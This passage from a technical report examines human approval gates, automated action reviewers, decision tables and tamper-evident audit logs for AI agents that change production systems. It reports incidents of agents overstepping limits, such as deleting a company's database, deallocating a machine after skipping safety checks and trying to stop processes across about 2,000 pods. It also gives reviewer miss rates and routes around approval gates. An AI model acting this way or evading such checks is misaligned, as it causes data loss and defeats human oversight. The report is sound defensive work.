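*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and ranks this among the least informative kinds of prompt. Short commands can be as hard to judge as long ones. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. An approver who has never opened the file can't tell from the prompt what they are allowing.

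Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval prompt helps. In one of their scenarios, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. The request is harmful only because the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows a few steps earlier.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. They saw one of four kinds of prompt:

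| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

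This is the best evidence that missing information causes bad approvals. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. People also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but this increase was much too small to explain the fall in harmful approvals.

People took about twice as long to judge the fuller prompts as the short description. The extra time is reasonable for one database correction, but an engineer with a hundred requests a day might soon start skimming. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that half of their requests were harmful, and that habituation could become the main danger when harmful requests are rare. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

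Approvers can also overlook information they are shown. The most frequently missed command in Wauters's game ran a script with a routine name, and 64.7% of players approved it. The script's contents, including a line that sent data to an outside address, appeared just above the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues propose that users judge the results of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their experimental filesystem lets an agent work on files but holds back its changes until the user has reviewed and accepted them, so the user doesn't have to predict what a command will do. The filesystem can't undo an email or a payment, and it still asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone.

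### Evidence that approvers can't judge

An approver may understand a command and still not know whether it is safe. The players in Wauters's game disagreed most about a request to read a shell configuration file, which 45.9% approved. Some developers keep passwords or keys in that file, so whether it is safe to read depends on the computer. Players also refused harmless commands. For instance, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of build output, which programs can normally recreate.

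Judging the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have required the same kind of local knowledge, since even an expert in Railway's commands would have had to look up which volume it meant. An approval prompt could have included the volume's name, but it would be harder to include everything an experienced engineer knows about a system, such as which job fails if somebody restarts the payments service at midnight.

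Approvers may also overestimate how well they understand agents. Almost half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all. In the survey, where people only had to choose an answer, 73.0% claimed full understanding, yet 62.6% of the same people sometimes doubted whether the agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

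This explanation has the weakest direct evidence of the three, because none of these studies gave the same prompts to experts and beginners. Professional experience isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the people in Yan's study, who had no software background, refused 60% of overreach when they decided on every action. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, though Yan's participants did have plain-language prompts about everyday matters. Some apparent ignorance may also come from poor prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly after the short description and 81.7% after the most helpful prompt.

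Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvers lose knowledge as agents take over the work. To judge a request well, a person has to understand the task, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what could go wrong. People normally learn these things by doing the work. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is uncertain how quickly an engineer's judgement would fade. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to notice fatigue and preserve their skills in the underlying work. The shop could preserve those skills by having its approvers do some checkout repairs by hand.

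## Which changes should wait for a person?

People miss many dangerous requests, and probably miss more as the number of requests grows, so the shop has to decide which writes an engineer should review.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that a person approves every write. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict which writes are dangerous, which agents judge poorly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models would act at once or check with the user first. All ten asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. People disagree too. The three computer science students who labelled the 156 scenarios were unanimous on only 79. A rule that covers every write avoids these disagreements. It is also easy to test, because any write that runs without approval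 is a fault. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found 15 commercial products that ask for approval while the agent works, and most of them ask about every command or outside call.

An operator could instead reserve approval for writes that are hard to reverse or that affect many people, and accept an occasional mistaken restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes a rule of this kind as a formula:

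*ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, *τ* is the lowest chance the operator accepts, and *B* is the most the agent may spend by itself.

But somebody has to work out which writes are reversible, and the command alone may not show this. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days is easy to undo, but deleting it permanently is not. A small write can also have far-reaching effects. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents edit project files freely but prompts the user about writes elsewhere in their home directory. One of those files might control the agent's own permissions.

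The case for an automated reviewer is that it can check every write without tiring and call a person only for a few. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have stopped it 720 times.

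The saving would probably be smaller in production, because a coding agent does most of its work in the sandbox, while every restart or database change happens outside it. The approval figures also don't measure whether the reviewer decided correctly. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour in a separate test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

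People could also approve plans instead of steps. Hossain and colleagues argue that people who approve actions one at a time can't detect harm that only the combination causes, and a plan shows how the steps combine. Users of Claude Code also reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully. But an agent often changes its plan when it learns something new, and Microsoft's engineers warn that if people approve only the plan, "everything after it runs unchecked".

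The shop could avoid this by having the agent investigate first and then submit a plan that lists its exact writes. The engineer would read all the writes at once, and the gate would create a bound approval for each one. Any write not in the plan would need a new decision.

### Azure's rule and the guard that may replace it

Azure SRE Agent's production rule is close to the first of these positions. It lets reads run, holds writes until a person approves them, and blocks deletions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent never runs a `delete` or `remove` command and sends the user to Azure's website instead. It also refuses all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys, and won't change a resource that has a read-only lock.

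Customers should check that the rule is switched on for every task. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, where writes wait for approval, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, which allows writes without approval. Review mode covers only infrastructure commands, so the agent can still send an email or post to Teams without asking. An administrator can cover those actions with the rules in Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, which allow a tool, deny it or require approval. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* offers the same three choices for each tool and sorts tools into reads, writes and deletions.

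These categories are crude. They require an engineer to approve the restart of a spare test machine, though little could go wrong. An ordinary write can also destroy as much data as a deletion. If an agent overwrites every customer's address, the old addresses are gone even though the agent never used a `delete` command.

In August 2026, Microsoft was still building a more selective guard, which would run outside the agent's reasoning loop. It would score each action on the operation, the target and the evidence that the action is needed. Low-risk actions with current evidence would run unattended, while actions on critical targets or without enough evidence would wait for a person. Microsoft's engineers call this the least settled part of their design.

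The following command restarts a virtual machine in Azure:

```
az vm restart --resource-group shop --name NAME
```

The operation is always the same, but under Microsoft's description the guard's decision would depend on the machine and the evidence:

| Machine | Evidence | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| `test-7`, a disposable test machine | It failed three health checks in the last minute | Run |
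| `test-7` | The monitoring service is down, so its condition is unknown | Wait |
| `checkout-3`, one of ten checkout servers | It failed three health checks; the other nine servers are healthy | Run |
| `checkout-3` | It failed three health checks, and so did the other nine | Wait: the cause is probably elsewhere |
| `orders-db`, the only database server | It failed three health checks in the last minute | Wait: the target is critical |

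This rule would have stopped the agent that deallocated a machine after completing three of five safety checks, as long as the request reached the guard. The guard should get the check results directly from the monitoring service, because an agent reporting them could be mistaken or make them up. Someone also has to keep the list of critical machines up to date, or the guard might treat a new database server as a spare.

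### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions. It then allows most reads and most edits in the project folder. The automated reviewer decides nearly everything else.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. Without them, the reviewer lacks some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or invented it.

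Microsoft's guard needs this kind of evidence, some of which could come from logs that outsiders can write to. A trusted program could avoid this problem by collecting only specific facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the reviewer whether there are any changes to lose. The shop's gate could likewise report how many checkout servers are healthy without passing on text from the logs.

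Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the reviewer blocks by default, including production deployments, database migrations and mass deletion of cloud storage. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. Saying "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a code branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

Auto mode has one built-in absolute prohibition, on sending private data or secrets to an outside destination, and operators can add others. To do something prohibited, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Operators can also require a person's approval for particular commands, whatever the reviewer would decide. But Anthropic warns that these approval rules match the text of the command, so a rule for `git push` misses the equivalent `git -C folder push`. A production gate should therefore convert each request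 to a standard form before applying such rules.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work. A production agent would need a way to queue the action for an engineer.

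Codex has a similar safeguard for a user who disagrees with its reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user's approval covers only one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused. The reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and tends to block when in doubt. If it blocks something, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

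| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to honest mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

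Anthropic has since improved the reviewer. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of synthetic attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be different. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Approval as a limited budget

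An automated reviewer could reduce the number of requests that reach a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block about eight of the dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If it sent each blocked action to an engineer, the engineer would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous. But about two dangerous actions would run without a person reviewing them.

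*Oversight Has a Capacity* examines this trade-off. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send almost all the safe ones to a person as well. This result is a real measurement, but it depends on one person's labels.

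Turan also measured agreement among three language models that reviewed the same actions, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict role. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the reviewers were models playing roles, this is weak evidence of how much engineers would agree.

The results about tired reviewers come from a simulation. Turan assumed that a person judges the first *C* requests perfectly and then gets worse with each one. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request *n* is:

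*r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

If *C* is 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of actions the guard should send to this person and how many dangerous actions get through.

| Requests before attention falls (*C*) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | If the guard sends everything |
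|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to a person is worse in each case, but Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that attention falls as requests accumulate. The simulated person also never recovers, whereas an engineer can take a break or hand over to a colleague. The results don't support requiring approval for only a few writes either, since even the best setting sends about two thirds of the actions to a person. About two thirds of the actions in this difficult set needed approval or blocking anyway.

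The model is still useful for thinking about what each request costs. The expected benefit of asking about a write is roughly:

*benefit = p × c × L*

Here *p* is the chance that the write is wrong, *c* is the chance that the approver notices, and *L* is the loss if it runs. Suppose one restart in 100 is wrong, the approver notices half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $20. Asking for approval then saves ten cents on average, which is less than the cost of a minute of an engineer's time. If one in 1,000 deletions of the orders table is wrong, the loss is $1 million, and the approver still notices half of the mistakes, asking saves $500 on average.

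Asking about too many restarts could also lower *c* for deletions. The shop would have to estimate these numbers for its own systems.

### Making mistakes cheaper

The shop can also reduce *p* and *L*, so that fewer writes are worth asking about.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud resources, can save a list of planned changes and later apply exactly that list. The gate could allow a plan that only adds a server and require an engineer's approval for one that removes a database. The shop should check that the dry run itself is harmless, since a command that sounded like a comparison wiped the live database in one of the incidents. A saved plan can also go out of date, so the gate has to check that the resources haven't changed since it was saved.

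A staging copy lets the agent try the whole repair first. This would reveal whether checkout still fails after a restart, or whether a corrected order causes a fault elsewhere. The copy needs its own credentials and must not have access to the live database. Testing on it won't catch every problem, because a database change that takes a second on a small copy might lock the live orders table for ten minutes.

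Deletion is easier to reverse if it happens in two steps. The agent's request hides the data, and a separate job removes it after a delay, using a credential the agent can't reach. The delay has to apply to every interface that can delete data. Railway's delay would have saved the PocketOS database if it had covered the interface the agent used. Private data may need a shorter delay if the law or a customer requires prompt removal.

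Backups limit the loss when something destroys data immediately. They should be under a separate account, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete or overwrite them. If the shop makes a backup every hour, it could still lose up to an hour of orders, so it may need a continuous record of changes as well. Engineers should practise restoring the data, because a deletion can still do a lot of harm if the backup takes two days to restore. Backups also can't undo a payment, an email or a leak.

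Finally, the gate can limit how much one write changes. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either saves together or cancels. If the shop allows the agent to correct one order at a time, the gate can run the update in a transaction, count the rows and cancel it:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET currency = 'EUR' WHERE currency IS NULL;
-- The database reports 4,000 changed rows. The limit is 1.
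ROLLBACK;
```

The gate has to issue the final command, because an agent that controlled the transaction could save the changes without approval. It also needs a limit on changes across the whole task, or the agent could make the same 4,000 changes one at a time.

The same approach works for machines. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers). Auto mode caught this, but a limit of five pods per task would have stopped it without relying on a model's judgement. For restarts, the shop could let the agent restart one server at a time and require a successful health check before the next.

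### A decision table for the shop

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking prohibitions first, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending everything else to a person, including any kind of write the rules don't cover.

Writing the rules down helps. Three of the models Pochampally tested followed explicit written rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, even though models were inconsistent when they had to decide for themselves. The gate should still enforce the rules outside the agent.

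Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they always approve. But people may be approving every proposal because they have stopped reading them, so before switching, a team should check whether the approved changes were correct and whether an engineer could have reversed them.

The table below is a starting point for the shop. It assumes the agent has task-scoped credentials, the gate collects its own evidence, and the limits and backups described above are in place. "Run" means the write can go ahead without a person's approval if the automated checks pass.

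| Operation | Default | When to decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one of several identical servers | Run after a failed health check | Wait if the others are unhealthy or the evidence is missing |
| Add servers during heavy demand | Run up to a fixed number and cost | Wait above either limit |
| Correct the currency of one order | Wait, because checkout may then charge the customer | Run if the invoicing service confirms the currency and the amount is small |
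| Change many orders at once | Wait, with the row count and a sample of the changes | Run on a staging copy |
| Deploy new code to production | Wait | Run on a test system |
| Return to the previous version of the code | Run if that version still works with the current database | Wait if the database structure has changed |
| Deallocate a machine | Wait | Run for a disposable test machine after every safety check passes |
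| Email customers | Wait, with the text and the number of recipients | Run for a fixed message to one customer about their own order |
| Delete a table or a storage volume | Refuse; a person does it outside the agent | Run for temporary data that the agent created in the same task |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | Refuse; the agent can ask an engineer for a new scope | No exception |

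## How is the gate audited?

An engineer can't refuse a write that bypasses the gate, because no request reaches them. To find such writes, the shop needs records of what happened and regular tests of the gate. Many companies lack even basic records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment.

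### What a record contains

Suppose a customer complains a week after the checkout repair that the shop charged them in the wrong currency. The shop has already destroyed the microVM, so the investigator depends on the audit log. A complete record of the correction could look like this:

```json
{
  "task": "repair-311",
  "requester": "engineer-17",
  "agent": "repair-agent-4821",
  "model": "MODEL_NAME_AND_VERSION",
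  "sandbox": "microvm-6c1e",
  "credential_id": "orders-b20d",
  "write": {
    "operation": "update",
    "target": "orders-db.shop.example/orders/58213",
    "arguments": { "currency": "EUR" },
    "resource_version": 3
  },
  "evidence_shown": {
    "stored_copy": "approval-screens/92c1",
    "hash": "SHA256_OF_THE_SCREEN"
  },
  "approval": {
    "id": "approval-92c1",
    "approver": "engineer-04",
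    "decision": "accept",
    "shown_at": "2026-12-05T11:38:20Z",
    "decided_at": "2026-12-05T11:40:00Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "committed",
    "at": "2026-12-05T11:40:02Z",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "resource_version": 4
  },
  "log_entries": [1040, 1041, 1042]
}
```

The gate has to save the decision before the write runs, so the log stores the request, the decision and the result as separate entries. The last line lists the entry numbers.

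| Part of the record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Requester and task | Whether anyone asked for this work |
| Agent and model version | Which other tasks might have the same fault |
| Sandbox | Which machine's code sent the request |
| Credential identifier | Which credential to cancel, and what else it did |
| Exact operation | Whether the database received what the approver accepted |
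| Evidence shown | Whether the approver overlooked a warning or never saw one |
| Approver, decision and times | Who decided, and how long the request was on the screen |
| Resulting state | Whether the write worked, and what to reverse |

If several approvals could have covered a write, the log should also identify which one the service relied on. Santos-Grueiro would record the identifiers of the evidence, the decisions of the gate and the receiving service, and the target that actually changed.

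The shop also needs records of requests that never ran, because without them it couldn't tell whether the gate refuses useful work. Developers use ordinary monitoring tools mainly for debugging, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that these tools leave out two things an audit needs: a record of who was responsible for an action, and protection against changes to the evidence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends logging the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These logs could show that the agent took the currency from a delivery note instead of the invoice. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check.

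When a task passes through several agents, one of them may drop or summarise the instruction that a person authorised. Surapani and colleagues want the original task and its approved scope to stay attached through to the final action. The harness should attach the task identifier to every call, so that no agent has to pass it on.

### Protecting the log

The agent's code has full control inside the microVM and could alter any log there. The gate, the credential proxy and the database should therefore each write their logs outside the microVM, as Managed Agents does with its session log.

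An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, could still edit those logs. A hash chain makes this visible. Each entry has a number, and its hash depends on its contents and on the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)*

The first entry has no predecessor, so the sample program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. If someone tampers with the approval in entry 1041, the result depends on how thoroughly they do it:

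| What the person does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the approver's name in 1041 | The contents of 1041 don't match its hash |
| Changes the name and recalculates the hash of 1041 | Entry 1042 still contains the old hash |
| Deletes 1041 | The numbers jump from 1040 to 1042 |
| Changes 1041 and recalculates every later hash | Nothing, unless the shop has a copy of a later hash elsewhere |

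Because of the last case, *aiAuthZ* lets the operator copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. If the shop does this every hour, someone could still rewrite the entries made since the last copy without being detected.

The shop's own administrators shouldn't control that storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same organisation runs both the agents and the log, an outsider still has to trust that organisation. The paper proposes recording the hashes on a blockchain, but a storage account controlled by a separate team or an outside auditor may be enough for a shop.

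A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or an entry that was false when it was written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. So even if the operator trusts the harness, its log shouldn't be the only record of what the agent did.

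### Matching writes to approvals

The production systems can provide a separate record of writes. The orders database records every change it makes, whether or not the request came through the gate. Reconciliation compares those records with the gate's log to check that each write matches one task, one credential and one approval. For a write that may run unattended, the gate's record of the rule and evidence replaces a person's approval.

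The table shows an hour of agent activity and manual maintenance at the shop:

| Write in the production system's log | Task and credential | Approval in the gate's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40, order 58213 set to EUR | `repair-311`, `orders-b20d` | `approval-92c1`: set order 58213 to EUR | Match |
| 12:01, checkout restarted | `repair-311`, `restart-7f3a` | `approval-92c4`: restart checkout | Match |
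| 12:09, order 58240 set to USD | `repair-318`, `orders-c411` | `approval-92c6`: set order 58240 to EUR | A different write ran |
| 12:20, payments restarted | No task, `admin-shared` | None | The write went around the gate |
| None | `repair-320`, no credential used | `approval-92d3`: set order 58266 to EUR | The write failed or is late |

There are four writes and four approvals, so comparing the totals would not reveal a problem. The shop has to match each write to an approval, preferably by identifier, since the systems' clocks may differ. If two writes match the same approval, the gate's single-use check has failed.

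The restart of the payments service needs attention first. An engineer may have done it by hand, or an agent may have found the shared key in a file. The shop would have missed this write if it had checked only the credentials issued to agents, just as PocketOS would have missed the deletion of its database. Reconciliation therefore has to include changes by people and scheduled jobs, as well as the thousands of ordinary sales that the checkout service writes to the orders database. The shop can recognise the sales by the service's own credential, as long as no agent can get it.

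An approved write that never runs can be harmful too. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an officer approves cancelling two military strikes. The agent cancels one and asks for approval again while the other strike is still active. The approval record would look complete. In the shop, a reconciliation program could raise an alarm if an approval expires without a matching write.

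Writes outside the shop's own systems need other records. A mail server can show which messages an agent sent, and the egress proxy can show uploads. Reconciliation doesn't cover reads, so it won't find an agent that looked at too many customer records.

One unmatched write shows that the gate failed, but finding none means little if some logs are missing. Raftari describes how Anthropic looked for evaluations where its models had reached real systems. The first review missed an incident from January 2026 because it left out some sessions. The shop could reduce this risk by comparing its list of tasks with the cloud provider's list of microVMs. A microVM without a task, or a task without a log, would reveal a gap.

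### Testing the gate

Reconciliation finds only faults that have already affected a write. The shop can find other faults sooner by testing the gate with dummy orders and a dummy service, so that nothing is lost if a control fails.

| Test | What the shop does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An approver refuses a change to dummy order A | Order A stays the same, and the log contains the refusal |
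| Acceptance | An approver accepts the same change | Order A changes once, exactly as approved |
| Denied target | A program uses the credential for order A on order B | The database rejects the request |
| Denied operation | The program tries to delete order A with that credential | The database rejects the request |
| Expiry | The program uses the credential after its time limit | The database rejects the request |
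| Revocation | An approver withdraws an approval before the write runs | Order A stays the same |
| Other routes | The agent tries a forbidden restart through every available tool | Every attempt fails |

The first two tests belong together, because a gate that blocked everything would pass the first. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* also pairs them, with one approved run and one refused run from the same starting data, and checks the effect in the data itself instead of asking a language model to judge. The project ran 3,300 approval episodes this way. It also distinguished approved work that the software running the agent failed to schedule from approved work that the model left out.

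The shop should repeat the three denial tests for every type of credential it issues, since each service enforces its own limits. Revocation drills should also measure how long each credential keeps working after the shop cancels the login behind it.

The search for other routes needs the most imagination. The shop should consider the agent's tools, shell and scripts, as well as the cloud provider's API and any setting that triggers a restart. It should repeat the search whenever it adds or updates a tool, since a tool server can gain new abilities after approval.

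The approvers need testing as well. The shop could occasionally insert a request they should refuse, such as changing 4,000 orders when the task concerns one. The gate would block this request even if someone approved it. Approvers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The log should mark each test once it is over, so that an approved one doesn't look like a failed write.

Suppose approvers refuse 40 of 50 seeded requests. Their observed refusal rate is 80%, but the true rate could be higher or lower because 50 is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval estimates the plausible range:

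*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 67% to 89%. With 400 refusals out of 500, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 83%, but that many fake requests would take up a lot of the approvers' attention, which the shop is trying to protect. Even if approvers refused all 50, a true rate as low as 93% would still be plausible.

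The calculation assumes that the 50 results are independent. If one careless person made most of the decisions, the interval mostly reflects that person's performance rather than the team's. Approvers may also do better on the test than in ordinary work, because people look harder for danger when they know about the tests. Someone who refused everything would score 100%, so the shop should compare the result with how often approvers refuse ordinary harmless requests.

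### What approval figures can show

The shop will also have figures from everyday approvals, which are cheaper to collect than seeded tests but harder to interpret.

| Figure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change that needs an explanation | Whether people read the requests, since most may deserve approval |
| Decision time | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the request | That a slow approver was reading and not at lunch |
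| Refusals by approver | Someone who accepts requests that colleagues refuse | Who judges better, if they receive different requests |

Small differences between engineers' refusal rates are often due to chance. Suppose two engineers each receive 40 similar requests, and one refuses four while the other refuses none. If both were equally strict, all four refusals would still come from the same engineer about 12% of the time.

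None of these figures measures whether a decision was correct. To check that, the shop could have a second engineer review a random sample of approved writes without seeing who approved them. It shouldn't reward approvers for a high refusal rate, or they may start refusing harmless repairs.

### Microsoft's five questions

Microsoft published five questions that its engineers now ask when they review an agent. It writes that a "no" to any of them means the agent isn't properly guarded, but this can't be right for the first two, where "no" is the safe answer. The third isn't a yes-or-no question at all. With that corrected, they make a useful checklist:

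| Question, shortened | Safe answer | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass what controls its tools, identity, policy or credentials? | No | From the microVM, try to read the harness's files and change the gate's settings |
| Can another tool produce the same effect without the control? | No | Try every route to a forbidden restart |
| How can sensitive data reach the agent or leave the system? | A complete list, with a control on each path | Put a fake password in a test log, then search for it in the agent's notes, memory and outgoing traffic |
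| Can the platform identify who asked for each consequential effect, what it did and touched, what data it carried, and on what evidence and authority? | Yes | Pick a recent write at random and reconstruct it from the logs |
| If evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous, does the action stop running unattended? | Yes | Disconnect the monitoring service from a test system and request a restart |

The last check recreates the conditions of Microsoft's deallocation incident.

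### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets logging and oversight rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but these rules don't apply yet. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

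The regulation didn't change the four main articles on logging and oversight:

- The European Commission's text of *Article 12* says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system.
- The European Commission's text of *Article 14* says people must be able to oversee the system effectively. The design must enable them to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.
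- Providers, the companies that supply a system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of that article.
- The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must also give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

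These articles don't require a person to approve every write. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain either. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such rules describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Seeded tests would give the shop some evidence about that.

The checkout agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that AI in critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it performs a direct safety function and its user is an organisation that an EU country has designated as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre could qualify, but software that manages fault reports or optimises a network would not. The July regulation, which appeared after this draft, similarly excludes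 systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

General security standards affect more companies. Control CM-3 in SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, requires organisations to review proposed changes to controlled systems, approve or reject them after considering their security effects, and keep records of the decisions. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires a documented reason, security impact, approval, testing and recovery procedure for changes to production systems. ISO 27001 requires change management procedures more generally. An ordinary change ticket can satisfy these rules without being a bound approval, so a company could comply and still run a different command from the one its approver saw.

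### Secrets and personal data in the log

A detailed log can become a second copy of the shop's most sensitive data. The approval screen for the currency correction includes a customer's invoice, and the results of the agent's commands may include passwords. The log should contain a credential's identifier but never the credential itself, and a filter should remove recognisable secrets before anything is stored.

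Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes Dreaming, a process in Managed Agents that reviews past sessions and turns patterns into memories for later ones. If a password got into a session log, such a process could carry it into another task. The shop should keep its audit log separate from anything its agents can read, even indirectly.

Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the details and including only a digest of them in the chain. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted details and adds an entry recording the erasure. The hashes still match, and the log still shows what the decision was.

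Some information remains even then. An approver's name may be part of the permanent record, and someone could guess a short value, such as a postcode, by computing the digest of every possibility. Adding a secret random value before computing each digest, and erasing it along with the details, would prevent such guesses. Blockchain entries are hard to remove, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes keeping sensitive material off blockchains altogether.

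## How do the three controls work together, and where do they fail together?

With all three controls in place, the checkout repair takes nine steps. Engineer 17 asks for it, and engineer 4 approves the changes.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides | If that person or component is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
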